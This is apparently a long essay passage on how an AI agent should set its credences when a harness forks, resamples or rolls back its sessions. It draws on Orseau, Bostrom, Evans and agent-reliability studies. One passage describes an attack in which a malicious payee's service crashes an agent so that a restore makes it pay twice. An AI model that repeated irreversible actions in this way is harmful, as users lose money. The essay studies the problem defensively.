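A session forks into A and B at 10:00, and B forks into B1 and B2 at 10:05. The branches have no labels. Suppose that the model always outputs its most probable next token and every branch receives the same input, so the branches' contexts stay identical. The agent knows the schedule, and each context shows the time.

| Time | Counting branches | Splitting at each fork |
|---|---|---|
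| 10:03 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| 10:06 | A 1/3, B1 1/3, B2 1/3 | A 1/2, B1 1/4, B2 1/4 |

At 10:06 the thirder rule, the halfer rule and Elga's principle of indifference all agree with counting, because the three points lie in a single history. Splitting credence at each fork is therefore a separate position, and rejecting the thirder rule does not commit anyone to it. The first part of Schwarz's rule produces this splitting if successors always share credence equally, while full inheritance gives each point 1/3.

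An agent that sets its credences by counting must change its credence in A even when nothing has happened to A, as in a small-scale version of Dr. Evil's race. Its credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the harness copied a different session, B, and would fall to 1/100 if the harness made another 97 copies of B.

Counting branches also gives odd results when the agent uses it to predict what it will see next. Suppose A and B will receive different instructions at 10:01. If the agent assigned A's instruction a probability of 1/3 at 9:59 because there would eventually be three branches, its expectation for 10:01 would depend on a fork that the operator could still cancel at 10:04. If it assigned 1/2, it would have to split its credence equally between A and B at the first fork and count branches later. An agent that regards both instructions as certain avoids the problem because it doesn't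 divide probability between them at 9:59, so its later credences have no earlier division to contradict.

Splitting avoids both results but makes the agent's credence depend on which file the harness copied. A harness that needs three branches could copy either A or B, and the three contexts would be identical either way. Splitting must also distinguish two successive forks from a single three-way fork, even though a computer may well write the copies of a three-way fork one after another.

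Longer chains make this worse. If the harness forks the newest branch ten times in a row, there are eleven sessions. Splitting gives the first branch a credence of 1/2 and each of the last two 1/1,024. Every session would therefore have a credence of 1/512 that it was one of the last two, even though two of the eleven sessions are.

*Sleeping Beauty, Cloning Beauty, and Frequentist Arguments In Anthropic Paradoxes*, a forum discussion, relates the same two patterns to ways of choosing a copy. Picking a copy at random after all the duplications are over gives every copy the same chance. Picking one copy after each duplication and following only that one gives the copies unequal chances, and in the double fork it would lead to A half the time. The post argues that neither procedure gives a copy's own probability, because nobody picked the copy and its first-person perspective is simply given.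 That is a fair objection to treating either draw as something that really happened. But an unlabelled session still needs a credence about which branch it is in, and a perspective that is the same in all three branches doesn't provide one.

Counting is the better choice for location after the forks because it matches the proportion of sessions in each place. Splitting would suit an operator who tossed a coin at every fork to decide which branch to watch and wanted to know which branch would be on the screen at 10:06.

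### Orseau's copiable agents

Laurent Orseau's multi-slot framework incorporates choices of this kind into a mathematical model of an agent. It appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a conference volume edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider (2014). Each agent occupies a *slot*, comparable to a computer. At every step the agents act, the environment copies some of them to other slots and deletes others, and each remaining agent receives an observation that includes a reward. An agent knows its own past actions and observations but not its slot number. In the cases Orseau analyses, the copies cannot affect one another, whereas forked sessions that edit the same files can.

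The agents choose actions that maximise their expected future reward, and a factor γ between 0 and 1 discounts each later step. A single agent's future rewards are clearly defined, but Orseau found no one obvious definition for an agent that may be copied. Such an agent could count only the rewards in its present slot, only those of its first copy, or those of all its copies with some weighting.

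His *copy-centred* agent takes the last option and uses two sets of weights. It estimates where it is by giving equal probability to every slot whose history matches its own, if the environment involves no chance. It values the next step by dividing each slot's weight equally among the copies made from it. Orseau calls the equal division arbitrary, but some limit is necessary because the total would be infinite if every copy counted in full and the copies multiplied faster than the discount shrank their rewards.

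Orseau's slides, *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014), offer two readings of the equal weights. The agent may care about all its direct copies, as in Greaves's view, or it may predict that it will become one of them without knowing which, as in the equal-probability view. The formula is the same for both.

In the double fork, this agent uses both of the disputed answers. Looking ahead from 9:59, it gives A a weight of 1/2 and B1 and B2 1/4 each, and it keeps those weights if the three receive different observations at the second fork. If their histories still match, it re-estimates its slot at the next step and gives each branch 1/3. Orseau does this deliberately, because the later agent will not have the information the earlier one used, and the earlier one has to predict what the later one will do.

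*Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) describes a situation close to the fork with a deleted branch. At each choice, the agent, which knows the rules, can stay where it is for a reward *R*′ or have the environment copy it to a new slot. If it is copied, the copy receives *R*, while the agent in the old slot receives nothing and disappears one step later.

Let *V* be the value of always accepting the copy. Half the weight goes to the new slot, which gives *R* and then the same prospects again, and half goes to the old slot, which gives nothing:

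*V* = 1/2 × (*R* + γ*V*), so *V* = *R* ÷ (2 − γ)

Always staying is worth *R*′ ÷ (1 − γ). The agent therefore accepts copying only if *R* is greater than *R*′ × (2 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the reward for copying must be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and with γ = 0.99 more than 101 times. If the environment moves the agent without leaving a temporary copy behind, the agent accepts the move whenever *R* is greater than *R*′.

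The loss is so large because each copy halves the weight of everything later. After ten copies, the surviving line has a weight of 1/1,024, as in the chain of forks. Even a single temporary copy would halve the value such an agent places on the surviving branch's work, though Parfit would regard that copy as almost no loss. A designer who wanted an agent to accept short-lived forks would have to choose different weights, for instance by counting only the branch that continues.

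A *slot-centred* agent that values only the rewards in the slot it now occupies never accepts the copy if staying yields any reward.

Orseau also considers AIXI, an idealised learner that does not know its environment and initially gives more weight to simpler possibilities. After enough experience, AIXI accepts the copy whenever *R* is even slightly higher than *R*′. The copies that survive have only ever received *R* for accepting, so AIXI never expects to be the one that disappears. Orseau then limits the possible environments to ones that copy and delete in this way, which in effect tells the agent the rules. A copy-centred learner then makes the same choices as the copy-centred agent that knew its environment from the start.

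The slides describe a human version. Every night, somebody duplicates a sleeping person and moves one copy to a blue room and the other to a red room. The copy in the red room is painlessly killed. After 1,000 nights, the survivor remembers waking in the blue room every time. These memories are not evidence that the survivor will be safe the next night, because any survivor would have them. Similarly, the context of a long-lived branch may record every fork the branch survived, but not what happened in the branches the harness deleted.

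## Resampled continuations of which one is kept

Orseau's sleeper survives by luck, since nothing he does affects which room he wakes in. A harness that resamples, by contrast, usually selects a continuation by how well it turned out, so the surviving record depends on the selection as well as on the agent's ability.

The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the harness forks the agent *n* ways from one context, scores the results and keeps the best one. The programming library in *Fork, Explore, Commit* supports this and several related patterns:

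| Pattern | How the harness selects |
|---|---|
| Best of n | Runs *n* continuations and keeps the one with the highest score |
| Speculation | Runs several at once and keeps the first to succeed |
| Retries with feedback | Runs one attempt at a time and tells each new attempt what went wrong before |
| Beam search | Extends several branches and keeps only the best few at each stage |
| Tree search | Tries several strategies, each of which can branch into variants |

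An agent that receives feedback on earlier attempts can tell that they happened. In a plain retry, the agent starts with the same context as in the previous attempt, as it would after a crash. Agents in parallel branches cannot observe one another. *Fork, Explore, Commit* also proposes an addition to Linux that would give the winning branch its parent's process number, so that the process would appear continuous to the program waiting for the result. The context of an agent whose draft is kept usually looks just as continuous, because the draft directly follows the request, with no trace of the other drafts.

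Selecting at each step can work much better than selecting among finished attempts. Suppose a task has three steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.3. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.027, and at least one of eight complete attempts succeeds with probability 0.20. If the harness instead draws eight continuations of each step and proceeds from a successful one, the probability rises to 0.84 for the same 24 steps of work. This requires a way to test every step. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of this kind on selected command-line tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, tree search from intermediate states had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than two attempts from a clean start. According to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), one common search method needs hundreds or thousands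 of speculative states, so a run inside such a search will probably be discarded.

### Eight drafts of one function

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write a function, and the harness draws eight drafts from the same context. Each draft passes the tests with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The harness keeps a draft that passes, choosing at random if there are several. If none passes, it keeps one of the failures at random.

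The harness keeps one of the eight drafts, and nothing favours any of them in advance, so each has a 1/8 chance of being kept.

The kept draft fails only if all eight drafts fail, which has probability 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058. The kept draft therefore passes about 94 percent of the time.

The kept draft passes with probability 0.942, so the chance that a given one of the eight drafts both passes and is kept is 0.942 ÷ 8 = 0.118. Since each draft passes with probability 0.3, the harness keeps a passing draft with probability 0.118 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.39, and a failing draft with probability about 0.01.

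| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.300 |
| Fails | 0.007 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |

A run about to write its draft should give itself a 0.3 chance of passing. The thirder and halfer rules agree on this because the job produces eight drafts whatever the test results. They disagree if the harness draws drafts one at a time, without feedback, and stops at the first pass or after eight failures. The number of drafts then varies, though the kept draft still passes 94 percent of the time. As with the crash risk of a restarted job, the thirder's credence that the present draft will pass stays at 0.30. The halfer takes the share of drafts that pass in each job, averages it across jobs, and gets 0.51.

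### What a run learns from a later reply

The programmer reads the function and asks the agent to add a date filter. The run that receives this message can infer that the harness kept the earlier draft, because nobody replies to a discarded one. Its credence that the draft passed should rise from 0.3 to 0.118 ÷ 0.125 = 0.94, even if it never sees a test result. It did not have this evidence while writing the draft.

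This inference works only if the reply came after the selection. In a tree search, the harness may add a command's output to several branches and discard most of them later. An agent that sees such output can infer only that its branch has survived so far.

The agent also has to consider what the harness selected for. If the harness kept a draft at random, receiving a reply is no evidence that the draft was good. If the tests let through one faulty draft in ten, the kept draft passes about 97.5 percent of the time but is correct only 79 percent. A harness that keeps the first success also selects for speed, so an agent that estimated its working time from its own record would underestimate it.

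### Judging reliability from a selected record

After 100 such requests, the agent's context would contain about 94 functions that passed. A run that treated this as its own success rate would estimate that its next draft had a 94 percent chance of passing, although the true figure is 30 percent. If it knows the procedure, it can correct the estimate. Let *q* be the success rate in the record and *p* the success rate of a single draft. Since *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

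*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*)

The answer depends heavily on how many drafts the harness draws:

| Drafts per request | Single-draft success rate that would produce a 94 percent record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.16 |

Selection also makes the record less informative. Suppose the agent is unsure whether each of its drafts has a 0.3 or 0.9 chance of passing, and its context shows 20 passes in a row. Without selection, that record would be about 3.5 billion times more likely at the higher rate. If each step kept the best of eight drafts, it would be only about 3.3 times more likely, because an agent with the lower rate would still have a perfect record 30 percent of the time.

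The formula assumes that drafts succeed or fail independently, but drafts from one model often fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all requests are beyond the model's ability, and each draft for the other half passes with probability 0.6. Single drafts still pass 30 percent of the time overall, but the kept draft now passes only about half the time. An agent that applied the formula to its record of kept drafts would estimate its single-draft rate at 8 percent instead of 30. To correct the estimate, it would need a log of the rejected drafts.

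An agent that knows how often a single draft passes can use its record to estimate how many drafts the harness drew. If the rate is 0.3 and the agent initially thinks one draft and eight equally likely, a kept draft that passes raises its credence in eight to 0.76, and three such passes in a row raise it to 0.97.

Suppose the agent must also state in each draft how likely that draft is to pass. The programmer reads only the kept draft, so 0.94 would be accurate for the statements the programmer sees, while 0.30 would be accurate across all drafts. The agent can avoid this ambiguity by reporting both figures and explaining what each refers to.

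### Whether identical continuations count separately

Both weighting rules require a count of the points in each history, and resampling makes that count harder to determine. A server can process the prompt once, before generating any text, and use the stored results for all eight continuations. Two continuations may also begin with the same words, so that the server performs the same computation twice. In either case, it is unclear whether to count one point or several.

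Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, similarly asks whether there are two experiences or one when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the view that there are two, and *Unification* is the view that there is one. The number of experiences is a separate question from the number of persons.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already. Under Unification, nobody could then cause or prevent any pain.

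In a 2008 mailing-list reply, a reader signing as Bruno calls this "wishful thinking". He holds that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are relatively rare and others common. His criticism has some force, since an unwelcome moral consequence doesn't show that a claim about experience is false.

Bostrom's other argument is about evidence, so it matters even to an operator who doubts that language models have experiences. In a large enough universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin and a few mistakenly get 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature because far more observers would get that reading if the temperature were 2.7 than if it were 3.1. If identical experiences counted only once, each would count once whatever the temperature, and a reading of 2.7 would not be evidence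 of the temperature.

The same thing could happen with software. Suppose 1,000 runs with identical contexts each read a thermometer in a room that is equally likely to be at 20 or 30 degrees. Each reading is correct with probability 0.99 and otherwise shows the other temperature. A run that reads 20 should be 99 percent sure that the room is at 20. But both readings will almost certainly occur among the 1,000 runs, whatever the temperature. If we counted runs with the same text as one, each reading would count once at either temperature, and the run's credence would stay at about 1/2.

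Zuboff takes the opposite view, that there is only one experience. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of a table, with surgeons exchanging matching parts until all the matter has changed places. The subject never seems to move across the table, yet ends up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that the subject was on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that two streams of experience exist throughout, whether we say that the brains swapped places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter.

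Bostrom also considers when one computation becomes two. He describes a computer made of copper wires, with an imaginary line running lengthwise through the middle of each wire and component. The line changes nothing, because current could still cross it to get around an obstacle. The computer becomes two when somebody inserts insulation along the line, because each half could then respond to its own input without affecting the other, even if both actually receive the same input.

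Under this test, the shared processing of the prompt counts as one computation, because changing it would change all eight continuations. From the first token onward, each continuation has its own context and random draws, so if the harness inserted a different word into one, the others would not change. The continuations therefore count as eight computations, even while they contain the same words.

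Servers complicate this because, as Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations for many chat responses. Even if one of these computations would produce consciousness when run alone, it is unclear what to conclude when it is interwoven with others. Bostrom's test still suggests that each request has its own computation, since changing the words in one request does not change the response to another.

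### How often continuations repeat exactly

With ordinary random sampling, long exact repeats are rare. If two continuations had a 0.95 probability of matching at each token, all of their first 100 tokens would match only 0.6 percent of the time. One-word answers and short commands repeat much more often.

A harness can turn off random sampling by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token, but even this doesn't guarantee exact repeats. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large open model answered the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Richard Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York"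 and eight as "New York City".

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which varies with how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

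Differences between machines have similar effects. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero in 12 settings that differed in the type and number of processors and the number of requests processed together. One small reasoning model produced different text in at least two settings for over 90 percent of a set of mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the figure fell to 2.2 percent.

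Operators can therefore get exact repeats if they want them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on Thinking Machines Lab's method, for a program that serves language models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that this method does not guarantee the same results on different kinds of processor, and presents one that does. Repeats may also be common without such a mode when the harness requests all eight continuations at once at temperature zero. The server may then process them together, and most standard routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in the group.

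Two runs can produce the same words even though their intermediate numbers differ slightly. The agent cannot find these differences in its context, so it has the same information in both runs. Someone who counts identical runs as one must decide whether such differences make them two. If they do, the number of points depends partly on how many other people are using the server, because server load can change the intermediate numbers.

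### Which credences depend on the count

Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin. On Heads, the harness draws one continuation. On Tails, it draws eight from the same context and keeps one at random. The agent knows this and, while writing, considers how likely Heads is.

If every run counts, there is one run under Heads and eight under Tails, so the thirder's credence in Heads is 1/9, whatever the agent has written. If identical runs count once, each history contains at most one point with the agent's present text. Let *r* be the probability that a given continuation matches the agent's text so far. The thirder's credence in Heads is then *r* ÷ [*r* + 1 − (1 − *r*)⁸].

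| Probability *r* of the agent's text so far | Every run counts | Identical runs count once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing written yet, or exact repeats) | 0.111 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.334 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.149 |
| 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.115 |

Counting identical runs once would end the dispute between thirders and halfers who reapply their rule as their information changes. No history could then contain two points with the same information, so the thirder and halfer formulas would always agree. In Sleeping Beauty, if the two Tails wakings were exactly alike, both formulas would give Heads a probability of 1/2.

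But the agent's credence would then drift as it wrote, for the same bad reason as under Neal's method. Conitzer's objection about the two random bits would also apply. Counting every run avoids both problems and matches the operator's records. In 200 such jobs there would be about 900 runs, 100 of them in Heads jobs, even if some runs wrote the same words.

The shared prompt creates a difficulty if the agent has to state its credence in Heads in its first token. A single computation produces the probabilities for that token, and on Tails the harness draws eight answers from them. An operator who scores every answer should want the agent to say 1/9, while one who scores each computation once should want 1/2. After the first token, each continuation computes its own next step, so the two ways of scoring no longer differ.

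Most of the figures for the eight drafts do not depend on whether identical runs count separately or as one, because they concern which texts pass and which one the harness keeps. If the drafts repeat exactly, all eight pass or all eight fail, so the kept draft passes 30 percent of the time instead of 94. The chance that the harness keeps a given run does depend on the counting. It is 1/8 if the runs count separately and 1 if they count as one.

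After the agent in the coin example reads a reply, only one run in either history has the agent's information, so its credence in Heads is 1/2 whether or not identical runs count separately. A halfer who updates as Lewis does ends up with a credence of 8/9 instead, just as Lewis's Beauty reaches 2/3 on learning that it is Monday.

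## Rollbacks to an earlier state

A harness that resamples usually picks one of several continuations before any has had much effect. In a rollback, the abandoned run may already have deleted files, sent mail or moved money. The agent's situation afterwards depends on how much of this the harness reverses along with the agent's memory.

### A restored agent in a changed world

When the harness restores only the agent state, the agent is like Beauty on Tuesday, whose memory ends on Sunday night even though Monday has taken place. The agent is closer to Beauty than a restarted job is, because its context still contains everything up to the checkpoint, just as Beauty remembers Sunday. That context may include an explanation of what the harness does after a crash. But unlike Beauty's first waking in Elga's experiment, which leaves nothing for her to find, the agent's first pass may have left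 an email or a payment.

After a rollback, the user's next prompt can affect whether the agent's situation looks the same as it did the first time. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code restores a conversation, it puts the user's original prompt back in the input field to resend or edit. If the user resends it unchanged, the model may receive exactly the same text as the first time. If the user adds "and leave the old tests alone", the agent may guess that an earlier attempt removed them.

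*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a restore can make an agent pay twice. A user asks an agent to transfer 500 dollars to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests, and the transfer succeeds. The agent then calls a service, controlled by Bob, that confirms receipts. The service sends a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new request, and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

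Zheng and colleagues tested whether an agent repeats an irreversible action after being restored to an earlier checkpoint. They used Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with simulated services, including a bank. The agent duplicated its action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one, so the restore caused the duplication, rather than a general tendency of the model to repeat itself. But the test covered only one model, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent. The checkpoint also came just before the irreversible action, where a crash does the most harm, so the trials do not show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. They also propose a safeguard that relies on a record of irreversible actions, but did not evaluate a working version.

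The payment went through twice because the restored agent used a new reference number. If the original number had been in the context at the checkpoint, the agent would probably have used it again, and the bank could have recognised the repeat. Zheng and colleagues attribute such changes in output to rounding differences between runs. A tool that returned a new random number on each request would have had the same effect.

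In a survey of twelve agent frameworks, none enforced *exactly-once* execution, a guarantee that each outside action takes effect once and only once. Users had reported duplicate emails and customers charged twice after a retry. These reports show that the problem is widespread, but not how common it is. A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used, so the service that accepts approvals needs its own record of which ones have been used.

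Frameworks also differ in what they repeat after a restore. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five of them with the same kinds of interruption, mostly without a language model. LangGraph repeated completed work after a sudden crash, even where it had saved a record of that work, but not after a planned pause. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had outside effects, despite a promise in its documentation not to. No two frameworks behaved alike, so an agent cannot use general knowledge of agent software to work out what a restore has repeated.

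In Khan's tests, the framework itself reran the work, as with the interrupted order for labels, whereas in Bob's case the restored model decides again whether to pay.

### A payment that may already have gone out

An agent has to pay a supplier 500 dollars, and its harness saves a checkpoint just before the payment. With probability 0.05, a crash follows the payment. The harness then restores the agent's state from the checkpoint, but this does not reverse the payment. This happens at most once per job. The restored run does not remember paying, and when it is about to pay, it has the same context as the first run had.

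| History | Probability | Points just before a payment |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 0.95 | One: not yet paid |
| Crash after the payment | 0.05 | Two: not yet paid, already paid |

At a crash rate of 0.05, the thirder rule gives "already paid" a credence of 0.05 ÷ (0.95 + 2 × 0.05) = 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.048. The halfer rule gives it 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025. For a crash rate *c*, the rules give *c* ÷ (1 + *c*) and *c* ÷ 2, so the halfer's credence is about half the thirder's when crashes are rare.

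Over 1,000 such jobs, the agent would face the decision 1,050 times, and in 50 of those cases the supplier would already have been paid. The bookkeeper reviewing the finished jobs gets a third figure, 0.05, because 50 of the 1,000 jobs would contain a double payment if the agent always paid.

An agent that learned it had been restored would know that the payment had gone out, because in this set-up only a crash after the payment leads to a restore. Most harnesses also restore after other failures. Suppose a crash before the agent reaches the decision also has probability 0.05, and that at most one crash occurs. The early crash adds no extra decision, since the first run ends before reaching it, so the credence in "already paid" is still 0.048 or 0.025. But an agent that learns of a restore now has to consider both kinds of crash. The credence of a thirder, or of a halfer who reapplies the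 rule, rises to 1/2, while that of a halfer who updates as Lewis does rises to 1/3. Among 1,000 jobs, 100 restored runs would reach the decision, and 50 of them would follow a payment.

A clock can provide similar evidence. Suppose more than five minutes pass between the checkpoint and the decision in 1 percent of uninterrupted runs and 80 percent of restored ones. In the original version of the case, an agent that notices such a gap should raise its credence in "already paid" to 0.80 under both the thirder rule and the reapplied halfer rule, and to 0.67 under Lewis's method. The harness would have to put the current time into the context, because a time saved in the checkpoint would be the same for both runs.

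Allowing only one crash makes this case simpler than Bob's. As Zheng and colleagues point out, somebody in Bob's position can trigger another crash after each payment. If 1 percent of payees did this and the harness allowed ten restores, 100 jobs would lead to 110 payments, 10 of them duplicates. The thirder's credence in "already paid" would be 10/110, or 0.091, and the halfer's would be 0.01 × 10/11, or 0.009. The two rules differ by a factor of two when there is at most one repeat, but by a factor of ten here, because the halfer counts the dishonest payee's eleven payments as a single job.

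### Memories of effects that have gone

When a rollback restores only the world state, the agent is certain of its position but has to work out which of its memories still describe the world.

Suppose the agent pays the supplier at 10:10 and enters the payment in the company's accounts at 10:11. At 10:30 the operator restores the accounts to their 10:00 state because of an unrelated error. The agent then looks up the invoice and finds it marked unpaid. If it trusts the accounts over its memory, it will pay again, even though it has forgotten nothing. If it relies only on its memory, it will wrongly tell the bookkeeper that the entry is still in the accounts. The rollback did not affect the bank, so the agent's memory is the better evidence of the payment, but the agent needs to check the accounts to know what they now contain.

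To apply this, the agent has to know what the rollback covered, which may be hard to guess. When Claude Code restores files, it skips any that a project reaches through symbolic or hard links, so those files keep their current contents. It warns the user that it skipped some files, but an agent that wasn't told might find one of its edits gone and another still in place.

If the agent finds a file that it remembers deleting, a colleague may have put the file back, or the operator may have rolled back the whole project. A colleague would probably have restored only that file, whereas a rollback would also have undone most of the agent's other recent edits. The agent therefore has reason to check the rest of the project before relying on any of it.

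### Runs that the harness erases

In the remaining cell, the agent and its environment are both rolled back. This would happen in the payment case if it ran in a sandbox with a simulated bank, whose records the harness can restore along with the agent. If a crash sends both back to a point before the payment, the agent doesn't remember paying, but a second payment does no harm because the first has been undone. It is less obvious whether the erased run still counts as one of the points at which the agent might be.

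If the run that was rolled back counts as a point in its history, the credences are the same as before. If it doesn't, each history contains only one point, the run that survives, and both rules give the same credences.

| The agent's possible position | Erased runs count, thirder | Erased runs count, halfer | Erased runs do not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the only run, with no crash ahead | 0.905 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
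| In a run that the harness will erase | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0 |
| In the run after the restore | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

The best reason to count erased runs is that an agent that left them out would put the probability of a crash at zero just before every payment. Over 1,000 jobs, it would be certain 1,050 times that no crash would follow, and it would be wrong 50 times. The model computes its next word in the same way whether or not the harness later discards the result, so an agent in a run that is about to be erased has as much reason as in any other run to allow for a crash.

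The argument against counting rolled-back periods is that a complete rollback leaves nothing for a self-locating belief to be about. Evans's *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?* examines an extreme version from quantum physics. A physicist in a sealed laboratory makes a measurement and writes down the result. An experimenter outside then reverses every process in the laboratory, including those in the physicist's brain. She leaves exactly as she entered, no older and with no memory of the result. Evans contrasts her with a patient who is conscious during an operation but is given a drug that makes him forget it. The surgeon remembers the operation and the hospital has notes, whereas the reversal leaves no record of what happened, inside the laboratory or outside. On some interpretations of quantum theory, it is unclear whether there is any fact about what happened there.

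Those doubts come from quantum theory, not from the missing records. Evans notes that we normally regard the intermediate states of a classical system as real, even if the system returns to its starting state and leaves no trace. An agent on an ordinary computer is a classical system, so its erased run took place.

Erased runs usually leave some trace. ChronoMem, a memory system by Su and colleagues, keeps an append-only log of events when it returns an agent to an older version of its memory. The decision to roll back is often a trace too, since somebody made it because of how the run was going. Part of an erased run can also affect the next one. Khan found that when a run returned to a request for approval and received a different answer, LangGraph saved the second answer but never used it.

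Evans also asks whether the physicist should care beforehand about what will happen to her in the laboratory, and draws on the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell's work on patients who forget their operations. Carbonell argues that a patient who will be given a drug to make her forget an operation should fear its pain just as much as she would without the drug, because her connection to the person in pain is the same in both cases. The drug spares her only the fear of being troubled by the memory. Evans concludes that if the physicist learns she may be tortured in the laboratory before the reversal, she would likewise be right to be afraid. An agent at a checkpoint is also connected to the run that comes next, whether or not the harness will erase it. Even if agents feel nothing, the agent's forecast for that run should be the same with or without a later rollback.

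The figure of 0.05 in the last column is useful to an operator who reads only the reports of surviving runs, because 5 percent of those runs followed a restore. Their reports are a selected record, like the kept drafts of a function. The agent can adopt the same figure once it knows that it has survived, for example because the user has replied to its finished report. For a thirder, ruling out the erased runs changes the credence in being the restored run from 0.05/1.05 to exactly 0.05. The agent does not have that evidence while it is still deciding whether to pay.

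### Whether forgetting can improve the odds

An agent that restores itself after every failure will remember few failures or none. This could suggest that restoring makes success likelier.

Rolling back after a failure can make a job more likely to succeed. Suppose an installation succeeds with probability 0.6, and the harness restores both the agent and the machine to their earlier states after each failure, allowing three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, a job succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The software does get installed more often, but because of the additional attempts. If the failures instead come from faulty disks in 40 percent of the machines, a rollback doesn't fix the disks, and 60 percent of jobs succeed however many times the harness tries.

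| Over 1,000 jobs | Fresh draw at each attempt | Faulty disk in 400 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that succeed | 936 | 600 |
| Attempts | 1,560 | 1,800 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 60 percent | 33 percent |

In the first column, restoring does not change the chance that a particular attempt succeeds. In the second, it lowers the chance that a typical attempt succeeds, because each faulty machine gets three runs and each sound machine gets only one. A thirder agent about to install the software should have a credence of 1/3 in success. A halfer would say 0.6, the share of jobs that succeed.

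Mitra (2009), in *Changing the past by forgetting*, makes a stronger claim, that an observer can escape a disaster by forgetting it. The argument assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A machine backs up its memory every day and goes back to the last backup if it learns of a coming disaster, which happens with probability *p*. It also resets its memory in a fraction *q* of the cases in which it has learned of no disaster. Therefore:

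probability of a reset = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

probability of a disaster after a reset = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, the first formula gives 0.1009 and the second about 0.0099. A machine that has just learned of a disaster is certain to face it, but after the reset the probability is only about 1 percent. In Mitra's view, the reset does more than erase knowledge. Because the reset memory is identical in branches with and without a disaster, the reason for the reset is no longer determined, and the machine can be almost sure of escaping. The random resets are essential to this result, because if *q* were zero, the machine would reset its memory only after learning of a disaster, and the second formula would give 1.

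Mitra concedes that the two probabilities multiply to *p*, so the resets appear to have no effect, and that both formulas also hold in ordinary classical physics. The machine also could not verify that it had escaped. In the classical case, suppose that 100 of 100,000 machines learn of a disaster and reset, and another 9,990 reset at random. The disaster still strikes the same 100 machines that had learned of it. Each of the 10,090 machines with restored memories is right to give a disaster a credence of about 1 percent, but none of the 100 has escaped. The many-worlds version has the same totals, because the branches with a disaster have a combined weight of *p* both before and after the resets.

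Mitra's conclusion therefore also requires that the machine in danger can continue in any branch where a machine has the same memory. Turchin states this assumption explicitly in the forum post *Magic by forgetting*. In its example, a man with a rare disease meditates until he forgets that he has it. His state of mind is now the same as that of many near-copies of him in parallel worlds, and only one in a thousand of them is ill. If he is equally likely to continue as any of them, he is almost certainly cured.

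A commenter replied that mixing people together cannot change the proportion who are ill, and that the expected gain is zero. Turchin then worked out an example in which one of three copies has the disease and all three forget whether they have it. The sick copy has a 2/3 chance of losing the disease, and each healthy copy has a 1/3 chance of getting it, so expected cures and expected new cases are both 2/3. Turchin accepted this, but pointed out that a selfish copy that knew it was ill would still gain by taking part. The commenter agreed, but added that the healthy copies would then have no reason to join. The scheme would therefore depend on them forgetting for some other reason, such as sleep.

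Another objection was that a person can hardly become identical to somebody who never had the disease, because the illness affects so much else in the mind. Software doesn't have this difficulty, because a harness can put three agents into exactly the same state even if one of them has just discovered that its server has a failing disk. After the restore, each agent should have a credence of 1/3 that its own disk is failing. When they test the disks, the agent on the damaged server gets the bad result again. Someone who identifies an agent with its state rather than its server may say that the agent could have continued on any of the three servers, but on that description too, one run finds the failing disk before the restore and one run on the same server finds it afterwards.

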